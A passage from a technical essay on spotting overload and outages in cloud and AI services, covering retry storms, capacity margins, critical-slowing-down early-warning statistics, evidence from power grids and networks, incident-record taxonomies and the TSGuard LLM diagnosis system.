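The queue starts to grow when retries, as a share of all requests, reach the fraction of capacity that new requests leave free. On a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, that share is 20% at 800 new requests a second and 5% at 950. A fixed alarm at 10% would go off too early in the first case and too late in the second. The formula holds for any number of retries per request, but using it requires customers' software to label its retries. Without labels, a retry storm looks like a rise in demand. Microsoft's engineers took three hours from the official start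 of the outage to rule out a traffic spike.

Queue age, which is how long the oldest request has waited, shows whether the work is still useful. If customers' software gives up after five seconds, an age of three seconds leaves some room, but at six seconds the server is producing answers that nobody will read. Ordinary measures can still look excellent, because the processors are busy and the server is completing 1,000 requests a second. For AI services, age is also a better guide than the number of requests in the queue, because one long request can take as much GPU time as dozens of short ones. Operators should count only the answers that arrive in time. If that count stays low, as it did at Twitter, after the load has returned to a level the system used to handle, waiting is unlikely to help, and the operator will probably have to cut the load or restart the service.

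Retry share and queue age usually change only once trouble has begun, but the margin can shrink hours earlier. Suppose the 100 servers in the earlier calculation form five partitions of 20, and the operator wants to be able to lose any one of them. On a normal day, losing one leaves 80 servers to do the work of 70 fully loaded ones, a margin of 10. With 14 servers offline for maintenance, losing a full partition would leave 66, 4 too few. The Teams move widens the shortfall to about 12. The margin would therefore have been negative before any traffic moved, even without accounting for the defect.

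This depends on choosing the right partition. If Microsoft had calculated the margin after losing one of its thousands of capacity units, the result would have been reassuring, but the relevant case was the loss of a region, which is roughly what happened.

The calculation also assumes that a server can use its full capacity. A more cautious operator would replace that figure with the highest load that the current software has already carried on the same kind of machine. If no server had run above 80% since July, the operator could have treated a load of 91% as a risk without knowing that the defect existed. However, a growing service constantly sets new load records, and nearly all of them are harmless. An alert for record loads would be more useful if it sounded only when a record coincided with reduced capacity or an unusual mix of traffic, as on 12 November.

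## Testing whether a system is recovering more slowly

Operators can calculate a margin only if they know the limit, and Microsoft's engineers did not know the load at which their servers would hang. Some researchers hope to detect an approaching limit without knowing where it is, by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. As a system approaches some tipping points, where a small further change would move it into a very different state, it recovers more and more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

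*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the idea that systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point, with examples from lakes, the climate, financial markets and the human brain. A queue of requests behaves similarly. Suppose a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second freezes for one second. If it receives 800 a second, 800 pile up, and its spare capacity of 200 a second clears them in 4 seconds. At 950 requests a second the backlog takes 19 seconds to clear, and at 990 it takes 99 seconds. An engineer could tell from these lengthening times that the server was near its limit, even without having measured its capacity.

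### Why fluctuations grow

One of Scheffer and colleagues' examples, slightly rewritten, shows where the slowing comes from. Let *x* be how far the system is from its normal state, and *d* the distance from the normal state to the threshold. With a constant *c*, the system moves at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*cx*(*d* − *x*)

*x* shrinks back towards zero if it is below the threshold and keeps growing if it is above. When *x* is small, the right-hand side is close to −*cdx*, so a small disturbance decays exponentially at a recovery rate of *k* = *cd*. If *c* is 0.1, a threshold 10 units away gives *k* = 1.0, and a threshold 1 unit away gives *k* = 0.1. When the threshold reaches the normal state, *k* is zero and the system no longer recovers.

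Real systems receive small disturbances all the time, so slower recovery should also show up in their ordinary fluctuations. If *x*(*t*) is the departure from normal at time step *t*, a simple model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + noise, with *a* = exp(−*k*)

The noise is a fresh random disturbance with standard deviation *s*, and *a* is the share of the old disturbance that remains after one step. It is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each reading and the next. At each step the old variance shrinks by a factor of *a*² and the noise adds *s*². Once the two balance, the variance *V* satisfies *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², so

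*V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²)

| Recovery rate *k* | Autocorrelation *a* | Variance | Steps until half the disturbance has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.16 *s*² | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 *s*² | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.03 *s*² | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 *s*² | 6.9 |

Most of the rise in variance comes as the recovery rate *k* approaches zero. When *k* falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the variance grows by only 37%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The fluctuations also grow as the threshold gets closer, so a random disturbance will often push the system over it before *k* reaches zero. For this reason, Scheffer and colleagues say that a trend in these indicators may warn of a change but can't show exactly when it will happen.

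Another reported sign is flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. A server group that keeps dropping out and coming back might be an example.

### From a recording to a warning

In *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) describe a procedure for power grids that would also work on a service's queue lengths or response times. They choose a window, such as the last two minutes, and remove slow trends from the readings in it. They calculate the autocorrelation and variance of what is left, then move the window forward and repeat. Finally, they test whether the two numbers are rising. Each step can create a false signal or hide a real one.

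Trends create false signals because they make neighbouring readings alike. Suppose an hour of one-minute readings fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and morning traffic also raises them steadily by 6 units. Their autocorrelation is then about 0.7, but it would be near zero without the trend. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues remove trends by smoothing the readings into a slow curve and subtracting it. But if the curve follows the readings too closely, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that indicate slower recovery.

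Choosing the window length involves a similar compromise. With *n* readings, the typical error in an estimate of *a* is about √((1 − *a*²)/*n*). For 30 readings and a true value of 0.5, that is 0.16, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7. With 3,000 readings the error falls to 0.016, but if they cover a whole day, the window can combine a morning when the system was stable with an afternoon when it was close to failing.

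The interval between readings matters just as much. Suppose a server's recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1 per second. With one reading a second, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. With one a minute, it rises only from almost zero to 0.002, because the server has recovered long before the next reading. If a monitoring system keeps only one value a minute, autocorrelation is therefore unlikely to reveal much about servers that recover in seconds.

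Either indicator can also rise because the disturbances have changed. If they double in size, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on their size, but it rises if they last longer, for instance because customers' agents start sending requests in long batches. The evidence for slower recovery is stronger when both indicators rise roughly as the formula predicts. If *a* goes from 0.37 to 0.90, the variance should grow nearly fivefold.

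To test whether an indicator is rising, researchers often use Kendall's *τ*. They compare every pair of values in the series, count the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtract the number in which it is lower, and divide by the total number of pairs. A series that always rises scores 1, and one with no trend scores about 0. The usual significance test assumes that the values are independent, but two-minute windows that start a second apart share more than 99% of their readings, so the indicators drift up or down for long stretches by chance. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues used rolling windows and compared *τ* with what a random signal would give, so their results probably look more significant than they are.

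A better comparison uses a null model, an artificial system that fluctuates like the real one but isn't losing stability. The analyst estimates *a* and *s* from the data, keeps them constant, simulates 1,000 recordings of the same length and analyses each in the same way as the real recording. If 200 of the 1,000 produce a *τ* as large as the real one, the rise is very weak evidence that the system is losing stability.

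### Evidence from power grids

Power grids suit this theory better than most engineered systems because demand can push a grid gradually towards a limit, as the theory requires. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) gives the example of Tokyo in July 1987, when millions of air conditioners drove up demand on a very hot day and the grid's voltage collapsed.

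Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues first tested their procedure on two simulated grids, one with a single generator and one with three. As they raised the load, autocorrelation and variance both increased minutes before the grid became unstable. They then tested it on data from the blackout of 10 August 1996, when the grid of western North America broke into five parts and 7.5 million customers lost power. They scanned and digitised about ten minutes of frequency measurements from charts printed in the official report. Both indicators rose before the break-up. A formula that combined them would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid separated, which might be enough time to cut load automatically but hardly enough for control rooms to discuss what to do.

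The researchers fitted the formula to 100 simulations of the three-generator grid and tested it on 20 more. The load grew by 21% to 27% a minute in these simulations, and every one ended in instability. The formula can therefore estimate the time left before a collapse, but it was never fitted to a case where no collapse followed. Without data from ordinary days in 1996, nobody can tell how often it would have given a false warning. Lines that disconnect also cause sudden jumps in the measurements, which can raise the variance even when the system is not recovering more slowly. The researchers suggest removing such jumps in future work and say that operators would have to calibrate any alarm on historical data.

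Later work on grids is cautious too. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions*, say only that the patterns are strong enough in some cases. The 2016 study that mentions Tokyo uses a model of the network to decide how to combine measurements from different places. This may well give a clearer signal, but it loses the main advantage of the original procedure, which is that it needs no model of the grid.

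Road traffic is closer to a queue of requests. *Stability and Resilience of Transportation Systems* (2021) reports the same signs in both simulated and real traffic before it became unstable, and uses them in an algorithm that estimates the risk of a jam.

Since 2021, Bury and colleagues have worked on replacing the fixed indicators with neural networks. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial data and used recordings from clusters of chick heart cells. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) follows their 2021 paper. A classifier can detect patterns that autocorrelation and variance miss, but it learns only from the kinds of collapse in its training data. To use one for an AI service, an operator would probably have to simulate the service, including its retries and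 timeouts, and train the classifier on both runs that recovered and runs that failed.

### Tests on computer networks

We found no published tests of critical slowing down on a live cloud or AI service, although companies may have run some privately. The closest evidence is one recording of an attack on a server and one set of simulated networks.

*Non-Parametric Early Warning Signals from Volumetric DDoS Attacks* (Nogueira, 2016) analysed a recording of a denial-of-service attack on 4 August 2007, in which many machines flooded a server with traffic. The recording starts at 20:50, and the attack begins at about 21:13, when traffic jumps from about 200 kilobits to 80 megabits a second. Nogueira split the recording into one-minute pieces and calculated four indicators from the packet sizes in each. In the minute when the attack began, all four moved in the opposite direction to the theory's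 prediction. But they moved in the predicted direction at 20:51, 20:52 and in a few other minutes before the attack, which Nogueira considers promising.

Chance could produce the same result. One of the four indicators is 1 minus another, so at most three are separate. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would move in the predicted direction in one minute out of eight, or about three of the 23 minutes before the attack. The recording also contains no ordinary traffic from which to estimate a false-alarm rate. Most packets at 20:51 were already 1,500 bytes, like those in the attack, so a simple check of packet sizes would have raised suspicion.

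Dabrowski and Mills (2018) ran a much more careful test at NIST, the US standards institute, and reported it in *Evaluating Predictors of Congestion Collapse in Communication Networks*. They simulated a network with 218 routers and about 258,000 other machines, and ran five detectors on the queue in each router. The load stayed the same for 50 minutes in one scenario and rose thirtyfold in the other. The table shows results for three of the detectors in the version of the network that slows traffic when packets are lost, as most of the internet does.

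| Detector | Routers with a false alarm under steady load | Routers where it was right under rising load | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation above 0.7 | 99.5% | 91.3% | 10.7 minutes |
| Variance far above normal | 36.2% | 86.2% | 10.5 minutes |
| Queue fills a quarter of the normally free space | 0% | 97.7% | 7.7 minutes |

The longer warning from autocorrelation is useless because the detector also raised alarms on almost every router when nothing was wrong. Dabrowski and Mills removed the false alarms under steady load by also requiring an unusually long queue, but this shortened the warning and made the detectors less accurate under rising load.

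Dabrowski and Mills blame the false alarms on traffic that arrives in long streams, which makes each reading resemble the last even when the network is healthy, but their procedure probably contributed. They analysed the smoothed curve itself, on which neighbouring points are always alike, whereas Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues subtract the smoothed curve and analyse the fluctuations around it. They also raised the alarm at a fixed level of autocorrelation instead of looking for a rise, and averaged ten simulations before applying the detectors, which removes much of the fluctuation that the theory depends on. Their results are good evidence against these two detectors and weaker evidence against critical slowing down in general. Even so, anyone proposing a subtler indicator for a service should have to show that it outperforms a plain limit on the queue.

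### Choosing cases because they collapsed

Much of the early support for these indicators came from records of systems that had already collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that selecting systems this way can produce warning signs where there was nothing to detect. The paper compares this to a Californian trial in which a mathematician calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. Several people in a large population may match, so the figure doesn't give the chance that the accused is innocent. Similarly, we can't work out how likely a collapse is after a signal just from how often signals appear before known collapses.

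To demonstrate the bias, they simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so the population wasn't approaching a tipping point, but an unlucky run of deaths could still push it over the threshold. They selected the 266 simulations in which this happened and calculated the trends in variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse. Many of these trends were significantly stronger than in simulations that survived. (The paper gives the total number of simulations as both 1,000 and 20,000. The larger number fits its remark that such a collapse occurs in about 1% of them.)

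This happens because a population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick series of losses, which makes neighbouring readings alike and far from average and so raises both indicators. Boettiger and Hastings don't count this as a successful warning, even though the population collapsed, because at the moment of the forecast it was still more likely to recover. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large fluctuation can look like a warning, whether or not a collapse follows.

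They also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the same 266 cases and found no sign of one in any of them, but they warn that this method may have the same bias. Experiments deal with the bias better because the researcher decides in advance which systems to disturb. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is strong evidence that the effect can occur outside a computer model, although it comes from a single pair of lakes.

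Other field evidence is less favourable. Scheffer and colleagues gave a rise in the variance of brain activity before an epileptic seizure as one of their examples, but the later study *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) did not support it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reached a similarly negative result for honey bees. An AI operator could ask the questions used in that study: whether the system can tip at all, whether a model of the tipping produces slowing, whether the available sensors could detect it, and whether the signal separates the colonies that collapse from those that survive.

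An operator would make the error Boettiger and Hastings describe by examining the hours before ten outages, finding rising variance in seven of them and building an alarm. The operator also has to run the same test on ordinary days. Operators can do this much more easily than climate scientists, because their logs cover thousands of ordinary days from thousands of similar servers. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, recommends plotting missed events against false alarms for each possible alarm setting. It finds that detection can be difficult even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

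### Failures that arrive without slowing

Slowing down appears only if a system approaches its tipping point gradually. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden, lasting change in outside conditions gives no such signal, and neither does a rare shock that pushes a system over a threshold that hasn't moved. Many triggers in AI infrastructure, such as a cut cable or a bad configuration change, are of this kind.

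Even a gradual loss of safety can leave the recovery rate unchanged. In the retry example, customers' software resends a request after five seconds, and the server clears the backlog from a three-second freeze in 12 seconds. If an update makes the software resend after two seconds instead, the same freeze starts a metastable failure, because requests begin to time out before the server can catch up. But a one-second freeze takes four seconds to clear both before and after the update, since no request waits long enough to time out. Neither the service's ordinary fluctuations nor its recovery from small disturbances would show that it had become far more fragile.

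The test misses dormant software defects for the same reason. The recovery rate depends on how the system behaves near its present state, and code that hasn't run yet doesn't affect that behaviour. If a bug makes a server hang once 5,000 tasks are waiting, the server recovers normally from any shorter queue. The Virginian data centres' rule about counting voltage dips stayed hidden in the same way. Some defects have gradual effects. Contention for a shared lock, which caused Microsoft's November outage, usually grows with load, so it might have slowed recovery on the busiest servers beforehand.

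Before some tipping points, the indicators fall instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the range of safe states narrows while the pull back towards normal gets stronger. Such a system recovers faster than before, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but a smaller disturbance is enough to push it out of that range. If an operator treated both rises and falls as warnings, almost any change in the service would count as one.

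*Entropy Collapse* (2025) claims to prove that "intelligent systems" in general collapse abruptly, with no warning in the measure of diversity it studies. The proof concerns a mathematical model in which feedback outgrows the supply of novelty, and it is an open question whether any real AI service behaves like that model.

In large systems, the signal may be hard to find. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can mask the growing fluctuations until the tipping point is very close. For example, an average dominated by 1,000 healthy servers could hide one group that is recovering slowly. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to compare each part with its own normal level and then calculate the variance across all the parts at a single moment.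 In tests on many kinds of simulated network, this made the signal much more reliable, and measuring a modest fraction of the parts was enough. The method resembles the comparison of machines in a training job, but it allows for differences in their normal levels.

### Causing a small disturbance on purpose

An operator can cause a small disturbance and time the recovery instead of waiting for natural fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues call this the most straightforward use of the theory, and note that the disturbance can be too small to endanger the system. Testing this way also avoids several of the statistical problems, because the operator knows when the disturbance happened and how large it was. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, showed experimentally that a living system recovers more slowly as it nears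 its tipping point.

If a measurement returns to normal exponentially, two readings are enough to estimate the recovery rate. When the departure from normal falls from *x*₁ to *x*₂ in a time *t*,

*k* = ln(*x*₁/*x*₂)/*t*

A departure that shrinks from 100 to 37 in one second gives a *k* of about 1.0 per second, and one that takes ten seconds to shrink that much gives about 0.1.

A queue usually clears at a steady pace, so the time it takes to clear shows how much spare capacity a server has. Suppose an engineer pauses a server for one second while it receives 800 requests a second. If the server can handle 1,000 a second, it should clear the backlog in 4 seconds. If it needs 8 seconds, it has only 100 a second to spare, so its true capacity is 900. The test therefore measures the limit needed for the margin calculation, on the software and hardware in use that day.

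Operators could sometimes use the disturbances that routine work already causes instead of creating one for the test. They restart servers, install updates and move traffic between groups, and logs usually record the time of each event. Recording how long the queue takes to return to normal after each one would build up a history of recovery times at almost no extra risk.

Recovery times vary for many reasons, so a single slow recovery is weak evidence of a problem. They also depend on load, so a fair comparison needs two groups of servers at the same load, one with the new software and one without, as with the two lakes. If recovery times typically vary by 30% from one test to the next, the engineer would need about 35 tests on each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% slowdown. Running that many tests is practical if each causes a one-second pause that customers barely notice,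 but not if each disrupts the service.

Testing one group also doesn't test what the groups share, such as the load balancer. Pausing one server hardly affects the load balancer, and it won't show what happens when half the servers need to restart at once. In some of the models Scheffer and colleagues cite, by contrast, a small local disturbance does show how close the whole system is to collapse.

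Small tests also can't find a threshold larger than the disturbances they apply. In the original retry example, freezes of one, two, three and four seconds clear in 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. Recovery time rises in a straight line, so an engineer couldn't tell from these results that a six-second freeze would never clear. Finding that out would require freezing the server for longer than the customers' software will wait. Twitter's test at peak load started a metastable failure, so there is good reason to try this first on an isolated copy of the service.

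## Using incident records to recognise a repeat

An earlier failure may have revealed a limit that small tests can't reach. If a server once froze for six seconds and never caught up, an engineer who knows about that incident will worry when the queue is five seconds old. This only works if somebody recorded the earlier incident and the engineer can find the record when only the first few symptoms of the new one have appeared.

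### What to write down

Incident reports often give only a single root cause, such as "software bug". Thousands of unrelated incidents fit that label, and two incidents that develop in the same way can get different labels. Recording each incident in separate fields makes repeats easier to find. The table shows five of these fields for Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026.

| Field | Question | Entry |
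|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What did people or monitors notice first? | Connections to email fail and gateway servers hang |
| Trigger | What started the failure? | The American traffic peak |
| Underlying cause | What was already wrong? | A defect installed in July, with 14% of capacity offline and extra traffic from Teams |
| Spread | How did other parts fail? | Users of hung servers moved to working ones and overloaded them |
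| Detection | Who or what noticed, and when? | Microsoft's monitoring, at 16:03 UTC |

An engineer who searches incident records by how the failure spread would find this incident among the self-sustaining overloads that Huang and colleagues collected, where the usual remedy was to cut the load. An engineer who searches by underlying cause would find it near Anthropic's token-selection bug, which also stayed hidden for months but never overloaded anything, so cutting the load would not have helped.

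The symptom field should hold what people saw at the time, in their own words. After an investigation, engineers tend to describe the symptoms in terms of the cause they found. An engineer facing a repeat doesn't know the cause yet and will search for different words.

It also helps to record which explanations the team ruled out, and how. Microsoft took three hours to rule out a traffic spike. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. If the same symptoms return, engineers can start with the check that gave a conclusive result last time.

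Language models can now write these records. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about software failures, argues that writing a report forces people to confront whether their explanation fits the evidence, and that generating one skips this step. The post includes no measurements, but a fluent, wrong explanation would do more harm in an archive that engineers search during later incidents than in a report that nobody opens again.

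### A rulebook and a check on it

Two engineers can fill in the same field differently. For the Microsoft outage, one might name the afternoon peak as the trigger and another the Teams move 15 hours earlier. A rulebook settles this in advance, for example by defining the trigger as the last change before the first symptom.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe a rulebook for incidents on a large Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. It has four categories, each with examples:

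- infrastructure, such as broken machines or storage
- model configuration, such as invalid weights or missing settings
- the inference engine, which is the software that loads a model and runs requests on it
- operations, such as badly set alerts

Two people independently labelled about a fifth of the incidents using draft rules, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. As a final check, the team labelled 31 incidents a second time and compared the results.

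Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four categories make up about 60%, 20%, 16% and 4% of the incidents, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 43% of the time (0.60² + 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.04²). Ranganathan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1. That corresponds to 29 matching labels out of 31, or 94%, although they describe the agreement as about 90%. With 28 matches (90%), kappa would be 0.83, and both values are high.

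The check provides little evidence about the rarest category, since a random sample of 31 would contain only one or two operational failures. It also can't show that the labels are correct. When an incident has several causes, engineers following the rulebook choose the one that appears earliest in the incident summary. Two people reading the same summary will easily agree on that cause, even if the summary's author began with a minor one. Microsoft initially blamed the November outage on a network capacity upgrade, so the label could have depended on which summary the engineers used. Recording several causes would avoid this problem, but the team would then need to measure agreement on each field.

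A language model can do the labelling instead. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to read each incident's description and the engineers' later discussion, and assign a three-level label, such as GPU, then memory, then a particular error. Three senior engineers checked 50 of these labels, and all three accepted 48. That result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 99%. Checking the model's labels is also an easier test than having the engineers choose their own, because they may accept a plausible label that they would not have picked.

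### What recurs

Yang and colleagues examined about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft Azure's GPU clusters between April 2023 and March 2024. GPU faults caused 52% of them. Over a third of those faults were memory errors, 19% were cases where the system could no longer find a GPU, and 15% were execution errors. They compare this with a study of ordinary cloud services, where about 40% of incidents came from bugs in code or configuration.

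They calculate a recurrence rate, *R*, by dividing the number of incidents in a category by the number of distinct fault types in it. *R* includes the first occurrence, so a rate of 1 means that no fault type occurred more than once. The last column of the table shows the share of incidents that repeat a fault type already seen during the year, which is 1 − 1/*R*.

| Category | Recurrence rate | Share of incidents that were repeats |
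|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8.78 | 89% |
| Networking | 3.15 | 68% |
| System software | 2.34 | 57% |
| User applications | 1.86 | 46% |
| Framework | 1.12 | 11% |
| Other | 1.11 | 10% |

An archive of past incidents should therefore be most useful for GPU faults and nearly useless for faults in AI frameworks, the libraries developers use to build models. Records of hardware faults also stay useful for longer. Yang and colleagues note that software errors often recur for a short time and stop once somebody installs a patch, whereas GPU memory will keep failing as long as there are GPUs.

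The average of 8.78 incidents per type hides large differences between types. With roughly 680 GPU incidents, it implies just under 80 types of GPU fault. If memory errors, missing GPUs and execution errors each count as one type, those three account for about 470 of the incidents, and the other types average fewer than three each. *R* also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types and on how many machines are running. If a company doubles its number of GPUs, it will see about twice as many incidents but few new types, so its recurrence rate will almost double even though each GPU is as reliable as before. *R* is also the same whether one bad server, like the lemon nodes at Meta, has the same fault nine times or nine servers have it once each, so the record needs to identify the machine too.

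Incidents that reach customers look quite different. Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 severe incidents on their platform from April to June 2025.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40% of the category) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates (26%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers (81%) |
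| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during a software release (33%) |

Broken machines account for only about six of the 156, probably in part because an inference service can send requests to another machine when one fails, while a training job has to stop. The two studies also select their incidents differently. Yang and colleagues searched for tickets containing words such as "GPU" and "PyTorch", which they admit may favour infrastructure faults. When choosing the 778 tickets used to build and test their diagnostic system, they also excluded those without a clear root cause, which are presumably among the hardest to recognise. Ranganathan and colleagues left out less severe incidents, which might include early, minor forms of later severe ones. Both samples come from Microsoft, and neither can include silent failures that nobody reported. Public databases of AI incidents, covered in a later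 section, also have gaps.

Finding a common pattern can lead to a fix. Many of the timeouts on the inference platform affected long requests. The front end timed out and returned an error, even though the model eventually produced an answer. Engineers began sending the answer in pieces as the model generated it, which kept the connection active. For one customer, this type of error fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues chose that customer as an example and say others improved similarly.

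A record of how each incident ended can also help an engineer decide whether to intervene. In 75 of the 156 incidents, the team only watched. Waiting may be reasonable if a new incident closely resembles those, but is likely to make things worse if it resembles a metastable failure, so the engineer needs to match it correctly.

### Why similar wording is not enough

The obvious way to find a match is to search for past reports with similar text. Software can do this by retrieving the reports whose embeddings are closest to the new report's.

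Yang and colleagues describe a case in which this would probably mislead. A user reported the message "invalid device ordinal", which means that a program asked for a GPU that the system couldn't find. The log contained an NVIDIA error code, and both processor use and network traffic had dropped. Restarting the machine cleared the error, but it came back when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between the version of the GPU driver software in the user's software package and the version on the machine. The hardware was fine, so replacing the GPU would not have fixed the error, even though the symptoms resembled those of a failing GPU.

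It is just as common for reports of the same root cause to describe it differently. Yang and colleagues grouped ten such reports by meaning and found about five to eight distinct descriptions, depending on the category. Some users send full logs, while others paste a single error message. A search by wording can therefore miss incidents with the same cause, as well as return incidents with different causes.

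Local knowledge also matters. In another case, GPT-4o attributed an error about a network device that would not open to broken hardware, and suggested a diagnostic tool to confirm it. That tool never works inside the software containers on those machines, even when everything is healthy, so its failure could easily have been mistaken for proof. The actual cause was that the user had included an ordinary network card in a list meant for the high-speed ones, and the on-call engineers knew which card was which.

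RCACopilot, an earlier system that retrieves similar incidents and asks a language model to name the cause, was right in 48.1% of cases on the Azure data. OpenAI's o1-preview, working from the description without any past incidents, was right in 62.0%. This doesn't prove that retrieval lowered accuracy, since RCACopilot used a different model, GPT-4o. The comparison is also a little unfair to RCACopilot because Yang and colleagues left out its stage for collecting extra diagnostic information, which was specific to email services. The lead over RCACopilot that they state elsewhere in the paper implies that it scored about 0.66, which is hard to reconcile with 48.1% unless the two figures measure different things.

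### How TSGuard matches an incident

Yang and colleagues built TSGuard, a system that treats a similar past incident as a hypothesis to test. Its archive contains past incidents with their root causes, a tree of 97 detailed causes under six main categories, and written rules about the local equipment. Experts attached diagnostic tests to most of the causes. A new incident goes through up to three stages.

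1. TSGuard retrieves the five most similar past incidents, and a language model picks at most two of them. TSGuard runs the tests for their causes, and the model decides whether the results confirm either one.
2. If neither fits, TSGuard works down the tree of causes. At each branch the model chooses up to three likely options, runs their tests and goes back to try another branch if the evidence doesn't support the first.
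3. If that fails too, the model uses the results so far to suggest causes that aren't in the tree. If none of them holds up, TSGuard sends the case to the support team with a report of everything it tried.

In the driver example, a wrong match to a broken GPU would cost a few minutes of testing instead of a needless replacement.

Yang and colleagues built the archive from the older three-quarters of the 778 tickets and tested TSGuard on the 208 most recent. That is how an operator would use it, since an archive can't contain future incidents. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*ₑ for each root-cause category:

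F1 = 2*PR*ₑ/(*P* + *R*ₑ)

Micro F1 pools all the incidents, so common categories dominate, while macro F1 gives each category equal weight. TSGuard scored 0.854 on micro F1 and 0.816 on macro F1. The macro score is less reliable because the test set had only two AI framework incidents, compared with 115 GPU incidents.

The first stage alone resolved 51% of the incidents, so about half were close enough to an old one for a search and a test to identify them. Adding the tree raised the share to 84%, and the third stage raised it to 86%. Running every available test and giving the model all the results worked much worse, with a macro F1 of 0.427, because the model gave weight to small, meaningless variations in the results. TSGuard's tests also took 63% less time, averaging 304 seconds compared with 830 for the full set.

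TSGuard tests the most likely cause first, which isn't always the fastest approach. Suppose one cause has a 60% chance and takes ten minutes to test, while another has a 30% chance and takes one minute. Starting with the more likely cause takes 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes on average, while starting with the less likely one takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes. An operator who knows how long each test takes should try causes in order of probability divided by time, highest first.

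TSGuard may do worse in practice than in this evaluation. Yang and colleagues print two of the incident descriptions, and both include a summary by an on-call engineer. In one, the engineer notes that all the links to a GPU are inactive, and the root cause was a failed link. If TSGuard received that text, an engineer had already done part of the diagnosis. TSGuard also did worst on the incidents where engineers most needed help. The 28 it failed to resolve in a single run had taken engineers a median of 123 hours to fix, compared with 52.5 hours for all incidents.

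TSGuard was also less accurate when the archive lacked the right answer. Yang and colleagues deleted one cause at a time from the tree and ran TSGuard on incidents with that cause. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75% for one simple fault and to 94% for another. For a version mismatch much like the one in the driver example, it fell to zero, but it had been only 42.5% with the right answer in the tree. They report no significant new kinds of incident during the year, but three deletions are too few to show how well TSGuard would handle one. The later section on new cascades explains how to estimate how many types an archive is missing.

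Newer models than GPT-4o would probably reason better from the same evidence, but they would still need a written record of which network card a particular machine uses. Building the archive cost under $18 in model fees for the whole year of tickets, although experts had to choose the tests by hand.

A five-minute diagnosis would be fast enough to help with an overload that takes two hours to spread, as Microsoft's did. But the evaluation used tickets about individual AI jobs, so it doesn't show that TSGuard can recognise a cascade. TSGuard only diagnoses problems, and Yang and colleagues did not measure whether its diagnoses led to faster repairs.

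### Six outages in six days

When several incidents happen close together, operators need to know whether they are connected, as well as whether any of them repeats an old one. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six major outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. The table adds details from The Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* and IBTimes Australia's *Workday Down?*.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
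|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A software defect installed in July |
| 13 November | Workday, which makes payroll software | Backup systems connected to live databases during a test |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A faulty router installed the week before |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
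| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |

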